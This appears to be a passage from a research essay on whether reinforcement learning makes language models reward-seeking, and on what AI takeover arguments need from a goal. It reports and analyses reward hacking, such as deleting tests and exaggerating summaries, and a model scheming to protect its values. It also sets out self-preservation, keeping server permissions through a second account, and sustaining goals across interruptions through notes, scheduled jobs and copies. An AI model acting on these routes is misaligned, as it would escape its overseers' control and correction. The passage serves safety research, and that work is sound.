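The effect may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, but did not find it. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, or o3's result may depend on details of one training run. Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking goes further than these two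 results allow.

According to the same reply, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes training Claude Opus 4.8 directly on a broad range of reward hacks from the company's production environments. The model became strongly reward-seeking but did not develop emergent misalignment. Learning a set of separate tricks would not by itself make a model reward-seeking, so the result favours a shared motive behind the hacks.

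The result also fits a version of the persona account in which the Assistant becomes a character who cares about scores but has no malice toward anyone. In Anthropic's earlier study, by contrast, learning to reward-hack made models more generally misaligned, so learning to cheat does not always imply the same character. Whether Opus 4.8 had one motive across contexts depends on how far its reward-seeking extended beyond tasks like those in its training.

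### How different motives can earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why training may not settle how many motives a model has. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions and may be active only in particular contexts. Training increases a pattern's influence when the actions it produces earn reward, and reduces that influence when they don't. Betley later adopted the term in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), arguing that researchers may understand models better if their vocabulary reflects how training works.

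Some cognitive patterns are motivations, meaning that they favour actions they predict will lead to a particular result. Mallen and Shlegeris intend this description as a way to predict behaviour, and do not claim that a network contains a separate part that holds a belief or a goal. A motivation can be as modest as a preference for closing every bracket in a program.

One way to predict which motivations will gain influence is to trace what causes reward. For a coding agent, these causes might be the number of tests it passes and a score from another model. A motivation gains influence if pursuing it increases one of these causes, even if its goal isn't reward. Suppose an agent wants to raise the reward figure stored in a log file. As long as passing tests is the only way to do that, the agent will do as well in training as one that wants reward itself. It stops doing as well once it can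 edit the log without affecting the score used for training, because those edits earn it no reward.

The same reasoning applies to the number of motives. Suppose a model is trained only on coding tasks and research summaries. A program scores the code by how many tests it passes, and a language model scores the summaries, giving higher marks to those that sound confident. A model that aims to pass tests when coding and to sound confident when summarising will get full marks, and so will a model whose only aim is to do whatever the grader rewards. The two models could act identically and get the same scores throughout training, and more training on these two tasks would not reveal whether a model has one motive or two.

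Mallen and Shlegeris call a mixture of local motives a kludge. It can include aims, prohibitions and fixed routines, so one model may pursue outcomes in some contexts and follow habits in others. They allow for two explanations when an AI seems to care about passing faulty tests only in some contexts. The AI may always have that goal but rarely get a chance to act on it, or it may have the goal only when something in the context triggers it.

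It can be hard to tell whether a model has the same motives across contexts or different ones in each, as Claude 3 Opus shows. In experiments, it schemed to protect values related to animal welfare in some contexts about animals, and values related to avoiding harm in certain other contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris note that it may have cared about both in both settings but had reason to act on only one in each.

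When several motives fit the training equally well, other influences help determine which one develops. A general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of local ones, but local rules are faster to apply because the model can act without first working out what the grader wants. Pre-training matters too, because it makes some kinds of reasoning far more common than others before reinforcement learning begins.

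New kinds of task favour the general motive. If a server task is scored by how long the service stays up, neither passing tests nor sounding confident will help. A model that works out what the score depends on, and sometimes acts on it, will score higher, and training will strengthen the reasoning it used. But developers may use only a handful of scoring methods, and then one local motive for each method would be enough.

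### The effect of varied training

Researchers have begun to quantify this argument. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, splits the change in a trait's average level into two parts. The selection part depends on how closely the trait correlates with success, and the transmission part covers changes in the trait itself from one round to the next.

To take an invented case of selection, suppose a model reasons about its grader in half of its attempts, and that these succeed 60 per cent of the time while the others succeed 50 per cent of the time. If the next round reproduced attempts in proportion to their success, such reasoning would appear in

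(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 54.5 per cent

of attempts. After ten rounds it would appear in about 86 per cent. The reasoning would spread in this way even if it did not cause the extra success and merely accompanied whatever did.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a version of this on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. It defined traits as features, recurring patterns that a separate program extracts from a network's activations. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, though the size and course of the change could differ between features. The equation's running total closely matched the measured change. This supports the equation's way of tracking change, but training on one kind of problem can't show what happens when training becomes more varied.

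Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rewarded attempts, split evenly among its environments. A local trick gains one point from each rewarded attempt in its own environment. Reasoning about the grader appears in a tenth of attempts in every environment, so it gains 100 points however many environments there are. Each local trick gains 500 points with two environments but only 20 with 50. A local trick and reasoning about the grader gain equally at ten environments. If reasoning about the grader appeared in only one attempt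 in a hundred, they would gain equally at 100 environments.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a more detailed toy model, finds the same kind of trade-off. Enough variety could make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, however rare it was at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability raised the variety needed by about the same factor.

Such calculations depend on several assumptions. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) explains that, in the toy model, rewarding an action must strengthen the motive behind it as well as the skill, and both must carry over to other tasks according to how similar those tasks are. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that reward-seeking has the advantage only if transferring it works better than learning local skills. The model must also be able to tell what a new grader rewards. Finally, the budget must be fixed, because if a developer added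 environments without reducing the practice in each, the local tricks would remain as strong as before.

Variety in training environments does not specifically favour reward-seeking, either. Doing what the user asked also works across environments, and it would spread as well if it scored as highly. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from tasks where doing what the user asked does not earn the highest score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason is that developers can reword training prompts to permit whatever the score rewards, which lets an instruction-following model score nearly as well as a reward-seeking one.

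### Hard cases and tests

Behaviour tied to an arbitrary cue is the hardest case for the grader account. Suppose developers rewarded a model for one-word answers whenever a prompt contained the word "banana". Betley doubts that the trained model would in any sense picture a grader who wanted such answers. The conditional misalignment experiments raise the same problem, because their models learned to misbehave near particular cues and showed no sign of trying to please anyone. A defender could answer that those models learned by imitating examples and that the account covers only learning from scores. The co-author who replied to Betley does not think pleasing graders explains all bad behaviour.

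Split personas do not readily explain why models talk more about graders as reinforcement learning goes on. Betley suggests that models use "the grader would want this" as an all-purpose excuse, and is about 30 per cent confident that this explains the observed behaviour. But the co-author points out that reasoning about graders seems to bring higher reward by the end of training, and that it also occurs where there is no misbehaviour to excuse. A simpler explanation is that this reasoning became more common because it was useful.

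Many AI models finish training without cheating in ways that would have been rewarded, which is a difficulty for the behavioural selection model. Mallen and Shlegeris explain that the models never tried those tricks, so training could not reinforce them. This is plausible, but if so, knowing what a reward system favours is not enough to predict a model's motives. The prediction about varied training has a similar problem, because developers train their leading models on many kinds of task, yet reward-seeking in those models still depends on the setting.

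Researchers could test the accounts against each other by applying Højmark and colleagues' method outside assigned work. In one test, they would give a model documents stating that the grader of a familiar coding task now rejects the usual shortcut, although the shortcut still finishes the task. In the other, the documents would state that a grader scores ordinary conversations and favors an odd style that users dislike. As before, a second copy of the model with the opposite beliefs would be the comparison.

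| Account | Coding: the grader rejects the old shortcut | Conversation: the grader likes an odd style |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routines | The shortcut continues | No change |
| Separate personas | The shortcut continues if the coding persona aims to finish the task, and stops if it aims to please the grader | No change |
| One aim of pleasing graders | The shortcut stops | The model adopts the style |

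The conversation test would be more informative, because a coding persona might itself aim to please graders. If the model responded to the grader's taste when coding but not in conversation, pleasing graders would be a trigger-bound goal.

A second experiment could train copies of one model on the same number of attempts, spread over five environments for some copies and 500 for others. Van der Weij and colleagues' prediction implies that the copies trained in 500 environments should rely more on strategies that work everywhere, so their grader gap should be larger even in settings far from training. Under Betley's account, the extra environments could instead produce more conditional behaviour, or a single persona for all difficult, graded work.

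In Anthropic's incidents, the newest model stopped when it realised that it had reached a real company. Betley thinks this model had probably had less reinforcement learning than the others, and also predicts that more training on hackable tasks would teach it to conclude that systems like the company's are simulated. A model whose only goal was to please its grader would have no general reason to misjudge its surroundings, because it could recognise the company as real and then stop or continue according to what it expected the grader to reward.

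Both accounts could also be partly right. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats motives as features inside a network that stay the same across environments and that the model uses to simulate personas. The coding persona and the summarising persona could then differ in their beliefs and manners but share a feature for pleasing graders. If researchers found this feature by studying only coding tasks and then weakened it, the model should both delete fewer tests and exaggerate less in its summaries.

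## What catastrophe arguments need from a goal

Arguments about AI catastrophe concern AI systems that take power from people and keep it, a much larger harm than the money a company could lose if a model kept a booking service running against its owner's wishes. These arguments don't require an AI's goals to be active in every context. If they did, a goal confined to agentic work would be much less worrying. But they do depend on several things that such a goal might not provide.

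### What the authors assume

Most versions of the argument start from instrumental convergence. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that some intermediate aims would help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents that want very different things are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims. These include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources. An AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would have a use for more computers and a reason to stop people from switching it off.

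Bostrom's argument about self-preservation starts from an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Such an agent can usually do more to achieve its goal if it continues to exist. Bostrom's agents keep the same goal, here called a standing goal, while their behaviour changes with the situation. For example, an AI with the goal of calculating pi might cooperate with people while this produced more digits, and turn on them once it didn't.

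Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) explicitly assumes less. It considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. They engage in agentic planning, using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They have strategic awareness, meaning they understand, about as well as people do, what would happen if they gained computing power or resisted being turned off.

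Carlsmith says he does not assume that such a system always plans or always has the same objectives. In his view, a system may count as a planner once someone gives it a task, even if it has no objectives the rest of the time. His argument therefore allows for a goal that appears only when triggered. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* is wrong about this version of the argument when it holds that arguments for catastrophe need preferences that stay the same across contexts.

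One of Carlsmith's examples has an activation condition. An AI runs an electrical grid for two towns, and during certain storms a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them. Carlsmith calls this harmful but no threat to humanity's future, because the AI isn't trying to gain power or to keep people from taking it off the grid. He considers whether the objective leads to power-seeking and does not ask how often it is active.

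Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) defines wanting purely by behaviour. An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. People wouldn't say a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares argues that long projects in a complicated world require this kind of persistence because nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong. An AI that is good at removing obstacles may then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. He adds that the outcome it pursues need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue.

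Kokotajlo and his colleagues go further in their forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems pretend to share their developers' aims. They expect conditional goals, which they call if-else compromises, and distinguish these from weighted compromises, in which an AI constantly balances several goals against each other. In one example, an AI thinks of itself as following its developers' written rules. In 95 per cent of situations it has persuaded itself that seeking high scores is the best way to do this, and it obeys the rules against its own interest only in the 5 per cent where they are unmistakable.

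Catastrophe arguments do not need a goal that is active everywhere. But for a trigger-bound goal to drive a deliberate takeover, it would have to make the model replan around obstacles while active, and it would have to extend beyond the task at hand. It would also have to survive interruptions, through memory, notes or other copies of the model, and give the model a reason to keep the permissions that activate the goal. Finally, what the model says or does while the goal is inactive must not undo what it did while the goal was active.

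### Replanning around obstacles

By definition, a trigger-bound goal guides flexible action, but it is uncertain which obstacles an agent with such a goal can overcome. A commenter on Soares's post points out that a chess program has an answer to every move but does nothing if its opponent flips over the board. A server model might likewise work around every technical fault and still stop when the owner closes the service. The agents in Anthropic's security exercises got past unplanned obstacles, but these are different from a person deliberately trying to stop the agent.

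Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a deeper objection in the same discussion. If a model wants an outcome only in the sense that it proposes strategies that adapt to obstacles when a prompt asks for that outcome, then whoever writes the prompt can change what the model wants. Arguments about risk depend on people being unable to control or test an AI's wants, so Christiano thinks Soares's argument gets much of its force from switching between two meanings of "want".

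Christiano's objection is a good reply to anyone who infers danger from competence alone. It is less reassuring about a trigger-bound goal, because the trigger may not be an instruction. If a server log activates the goal, changing the prompt does not remove the log. Some of the agents in the stock-trading simulation kept pursuing profit after the researchers rewrote their instructions to ask for lower emissions. The objection therefore holds to the extent that developers know what the trigger is and can change it.

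Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that useful AI systems need to be so relentless. A utility maximiser always does whatever best serves a single ranking of outcomes, so it would have reason to control almost everything. No physical system can do the necessary calculations, so Grace calls real goal-seeking systems "pseudo-agents". A weak pseudo-agent makes some outcome much more likely without searching for strange new ways to achieve it. She imagines AI systems that forecast Walmart's markets and plan how to make it profitable, but whose plans never include building nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because they did not learn that kind of behaviour.

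Grace also thinks customers might prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. But the same customers will want AI to finish long projects even when plans fail, which creates demand for the persistence Soares describes. Grace herself says that humans may not have gone very far towards utility maximisation but are already close enough to be alarming. She points out that how much goal-directedness a disaster would take is an empirical question, and nobody has measured it.

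### Aims that outlast the task

Joseph Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an episode as the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about the consequences of its actions. If training lasts six months, nothing that happens afterwards can affect it, so the episode can't be longer than six months and may be far shorter. A model whose goal ends with the episode has little to gain from power that only becomes useful later. Grace makes the same point with the example of a person who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of them, and so has no reason to save up for better chess lessons.

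Training does not directly push a model to care about what happens after the episode. In one test that Carlsmith describes, an agent could take one point of reward each day or give ten points to the next day's agent. A basic reinforcement learning method taught it to take the point. Training can also work against longer-term aims. If a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within a century, it gets no reward, and the aim behind the letter weakens. Developers could also deliberately offer a model that collects gold coins a chance to trade coins now for more later, then train it to refuse.

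However, these pressures only work when pursuing the longer aim reduces the model's reward. Goals have no time limit by default, so a model with the goal of solving the problem may still have that goal after the five minutes are up. In the booking case, keeping the service up during the task and keeping it up for years may require the same command, one that sets up a scheduled job. Training scores would then not distinguish a model whose goal covers only the next hour from one whose goal extends over the next decade.

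A model may also measure time differently from its developers. Carlsmith suggests, for example, that it might learn to finish within 100 clicks because that was its limit in training. Such a limit doesn't specify how long the results should last.

The coin test can also miss a long-term goal. A model that recognizes it is in training might turn down the later coins to protect that goal. If the goal is trigger-bound, developers would also have to make the offer in a setting that activates it, because a model that showed no interest in later coins during a conversation might still sacrifice a great deal for them when working on a server.

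Short-term goals are not completely safe either. In his earlier report, Carlsmith accepts that they give an AI less reason to deceive people or gather resources, but notes that a very capable system could do a lot of harm quickly. He also expects demand for AI that can run factories and companies, which requires longer-term goals. Even a modest goal can keep an AI working indefinitely if nothing limits the effort it spends. Bostrom describes an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and then keeps acquiring resources to check that there are 32. It does so only if checking carries no penalty, so a small penalty for each extra step would probably stop it.

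### Surviving interruptions

Long projects get interrupted when a run ends, when the software shortens the record of past steps to fit the model's input, or when another copy of the model takes over. Bostrom observes that software agents can copy themselves and move between machines, so the survival of one running program may matter less to them than the survival of its goal. In Kokotajlo's imagined future, copies of an AI share their internal states through a large database that people cannot interpret.

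The following figures are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that a plan to keep the booking service running takes 200 steps, and that the goal stays active from each step to the next with probability *p*, whatever happened before. The chance that it never lapses is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* (200 times) = *p*^200.

If a goal has a 0.99 chance of persisting through each step, independent of the other steps, its chance of lasting 200 steps is 0.13. If the chance per step is 0.999, its chance of lasting 200 steps is 0.82. A goal that seems almost perfectly stable over ten steps may therefore be unlikely to last through a long project.

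Now suppose that the model writes its plan to a file at the start. Whenever the goal has lapsed, there is a 20 per cent chance at each step that the model reads the file and that this restores the goal. A lapse then lasts five steps on average. With *p* at 0.99, the active periods between lapses last 100 steps on average, so in the long run the goal is active for

100 / (100 + 5) = 95 per cent

of the time. A lapse now delays the plan instead of ending it.

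| Chance of a lapse at each step | Written plan | Chance that the goal is active at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | Restores the goal with probability 0.2 per step | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | Restores the goal with probability 0.02 per step | 67% |

Even a plan that works a tenth as often makes a large difference. Without one, reducing the lapses may also matter less than one would expect from the figures, because real lapses would probably not be independent. The cues that activate a goal tend to stay in the model's input from one step to the next. Suppose the cues are steady in half of all runs and the goal never lapses in those runs, while in the other half it lapses with probability 0.02 per step. The average chance of a lapse at the first step is still 1 in 100, but 51 per cent of runs now reach step 200 without one.

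A written plan could reactivate a model's inactive goal by recreating the condition that triggers it, even if the plan is not itself a goal. A line such as "open the server log and continue from there" might be enough, and so might a scheduled job that starts a new run with server tools. While the goal stays inactive, the plan is just text to the model, which might ignore it or show it to the owner.

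The experiments on inherited goal drift make this more plausible, since a record of an older model's choices led some newer models to drift from their assigned goal. But engineers can find and delete notes more easily than a disposition stored in the weights.

### Keeping the permissions

If a goal is active only while the model has a server login, revoking the login ends the pursuit as effectively as a shutdown would. The model could foresee this while the goal is active. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because it will do more for its present goal in future if it keeps that goal. By the same reasoning, a model whose goal depends on a trigger has a reason to protect that trigger, for example by creating a second account.

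Many human wants do not seem to work this way. One commenter on Soares's post compares them to an apple-pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they are not, with no effort to keep it going. The commenter enjoys getting outdoors every day but does nothing to protect that desire from change. Another commenter replies that a pie business only serves deeper aims, such as money and status, and that those do persist.

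For the server model, the answer depends on what the goal is. If the goal is to complete whatever the user has assigned, the login is no longer useful once the assignment ends. If the goal is for the service to run next year, the model has a reason to keep access, though a weak one if the service would run just as well without it.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that power helps agents achieve many different goals, that agents are likely to pursue it for that reason, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last supports the argument for catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

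He applies this to mathematical results by Alexander Turner, of the maze study, and colleagues. Roughly, they proved that an agent does at least as well by keeping more options open, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states it can reach. In their model, shutdown is a single state the agent can't leave, so avoiding it is better under most rewards. In a simplified example, an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and each state is equally likely to be the best one for its goal. The agent will then avoid shutdown nine times out of ten.

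Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If the designers in the simplified case replaced shutdown with 90 such states, the agent would enter Dreamland with probability 90/99, or about 91 per cent. Either a sophisticated agent would notice that these states are much the same, and counting states would not help much to predict what it does, or designers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. Thorstad also objects that developers do not choose rewards at random.

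These are strong objections to inferring a takeover from a theorem, but the premise about permissions is much more modest. Thorstad himself cites Dmitri Gallow's finding that, even with few assumptions about designers, agents would tend to preserve their options and current goals. Both tendencies would favour keeping a login. To conclude that the model would disempower humanity, one would still have to show that it values its goal enough to accept enormous harm to people.

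Thorstad's bank example also relies on his other values being active while he considers the robbery. A review of Soares's post similarly argues that an AI might want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that the wish for integrity might be stronger. But if a model learned integrity mainly in conversation, that restraint could be weak when it works on a server. Similarly, in four of five tested models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model had tools. Thorstad notes that existing models can reproduce many human moral judgements, but most of that evidence comes from text answers, and models have sometimes refused a request in text while carrying it out with a tool call. Context-dependence could therefore remove some of the restraint his objection depends on, unless developers also train that restraint in agentic work.

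Carlsmith also considers that this premise could fail if a model plans skilfully but never considers plans that involve seeking power, because training discouraged such thinking. He regards this as possible and would welcome it, but thinks it might be hard to achieve, since the model would have to keep overlooking a useful option it could understand.

### While the goal is inactive

Between server tasks, the same model may talk to the owner, review other agents' work or take part in further training. Unlike a standing goal, a trigger-bound goal could not influence the model's behavior in these other settings, so this premise is the hardest one for it to meet. If the owner asked about the server in conversation, a model with no current goal of keeping the service up might mention the second account and help remove the copies.

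Bostrom discusses a character with a similar problem, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. On other days of the week, this man doesn't care what he will suffer on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Monday. When Tuesday came, he would mind the agony as much as anyone. Bostrom argues that someone like this could still be extremely intelligent. Intelligence alone therefore would not stop a model from undermining, in conversation, a goal it will pursue on the server the next day.

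Kokotajlo gives a more ordinary example, a person who adopts an activist group's goals at its meetings and an employer's goals at work. This person misses chances to help each group while with the other and, for example, never thinks to ask the activists for feedback on an advertising campaign. Missing such chances would slow a takeover, but actively undoing progress toward the goal would do more to stop it.

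The earlier illustration can include this. Keep the 1-in-100 chance of a lapse and the written plan that restores the goal with probability 0.2 per step. Now add a 5 per cent chance, at every step during a lapse, that the model does something that ends the project for good, such as showing the file to the owner. A fifth of all lapses would end the project, since

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 20 per cent.

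The chance that the goal is active at step 200 falls from 95 to 66 per cent. Over a project of several thousand steps, the goal would almost certainly fail unless lapses became much rarer.

That result depends on the inactive model having a chance to interfere. A copy that talks to the owner may know nothing about what another copy did on the server, and the owner may not think to ask. Some actions are also irreversible, and a widely used agent might spend very little time in conversation. In Kokotajlo's scenario, 200,000 copies work inside the company, effectively as their own research organisation. If every setting they worked in activated the goal, the difference between a trigger-bound goal and a standing one would hardly matter in practice.

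Further training could also undo the goal, though a trigger-bound goal may be harder to undo than a standing one. A model with a standing goal might scheme to keep developers from changing it, but Carlsmith doubts that this would reliably protect the goal, because training keeps adjusting the weights even while the model behaves as developers want. A goal that is active only on servers might survive training in conversation without any scheming, because that training doesn't reach it. In the earlier Anthropic study, much of the misalignment in agentic tests remained after safety training in conversation.

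If a goal is trigger-bound rather than standing, developers could therefore still get help from the model when the goal is inactive. In a setting that does not activate the goal, they could give a copy of the model the full record of a server run and ask what the run had changed and how to reverse it. They would first have to know which settings are safe, since the server commands in the record might themselves activate the goal.

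### Harm from habit alone

An AI with no goal could still cause a disaster if people gave its routines enough power. Grace imagines a system that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It would not tend to look for new ways of tidying, and nothing would push it to become more goal-directed. But the same rules could do damage in a house the designer had not anticipated.

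Suppose 20,000 companies use copies of one model to look after their servers. In training, deleting old backups usually fixed a full disk, and the model now does this out of habit. One night a faulty software update fills the disks at all the companies, and every copy deletes the backups within the hour. Human administrators would have made different mistakes, or none, but the copies all make the same one because they share the same weights and respond to the same cue. If they controlled power stations or weapons instead of servers, a shared habit could kill many people.

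Unlike a system attempting a deliberate takeover, a routine that caused such harm would not hide evidence, wait until nobody was watching, or look for a new route when engineers cut off its access. Carlsmith compares ordinary accidents to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to avoid being cleaned up. The system could do only as much damage as its existing power allowed. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct such a problem before it threatened humanity as a whole.

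His reasoning is weaker if the damage is very fast, if people depend too heavily on the systems to switch them off, or if the habit involves copying. Carlsmith says pathogens and computer viruses resemble power-seeking AI more closely than contamination does, although they have no intelligence or plans. If a model routinely installed copies of itself, and small differences made some copies harder to remove, those copies would become more common. The population could adapt to people's defences even though no single copy was pursuing a goal.

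The defences against these two dangers only partly overlap. Limiting what any one model controls helps against both. Using several different models and keeping the ability to work without them are especially useful against shared habits. Defences against a model that replans need to keep working when the model is trying to get round them.

### The three readings compared

A standing goal does not necessarily meet all five premises, because a permanent goal can still require very little. Failing the premises does not always make a routine harmless, since the routine can recur whenever its cue does. The table shows what each reading of the server model implies.

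| Premise | Routine | Trigger-bound goal | Standing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replans around obstacles | No, though it may include many practised responses | Yes, while active | Yes, whenever it can act |
| Content reaches beyond the episode | It aims at nothing, though its effects may last | Possible, even if the goal is active only briefly | Possible, but not guaranteed |
| Survives interruptions | It returns when the cue returns | Only if the cue returns, perhaps through notes or other copies | Yes, unless training changes it |
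| Gives reason to keep the permissions | No | Yes, if future access would serve its content | Yes, if future access would serve its content |
| Is not undone while inactive | Nothing protects its effects | Doubtful, since the model may help to reverse its own work | It is never inactive, so the model can protect it in conversation |
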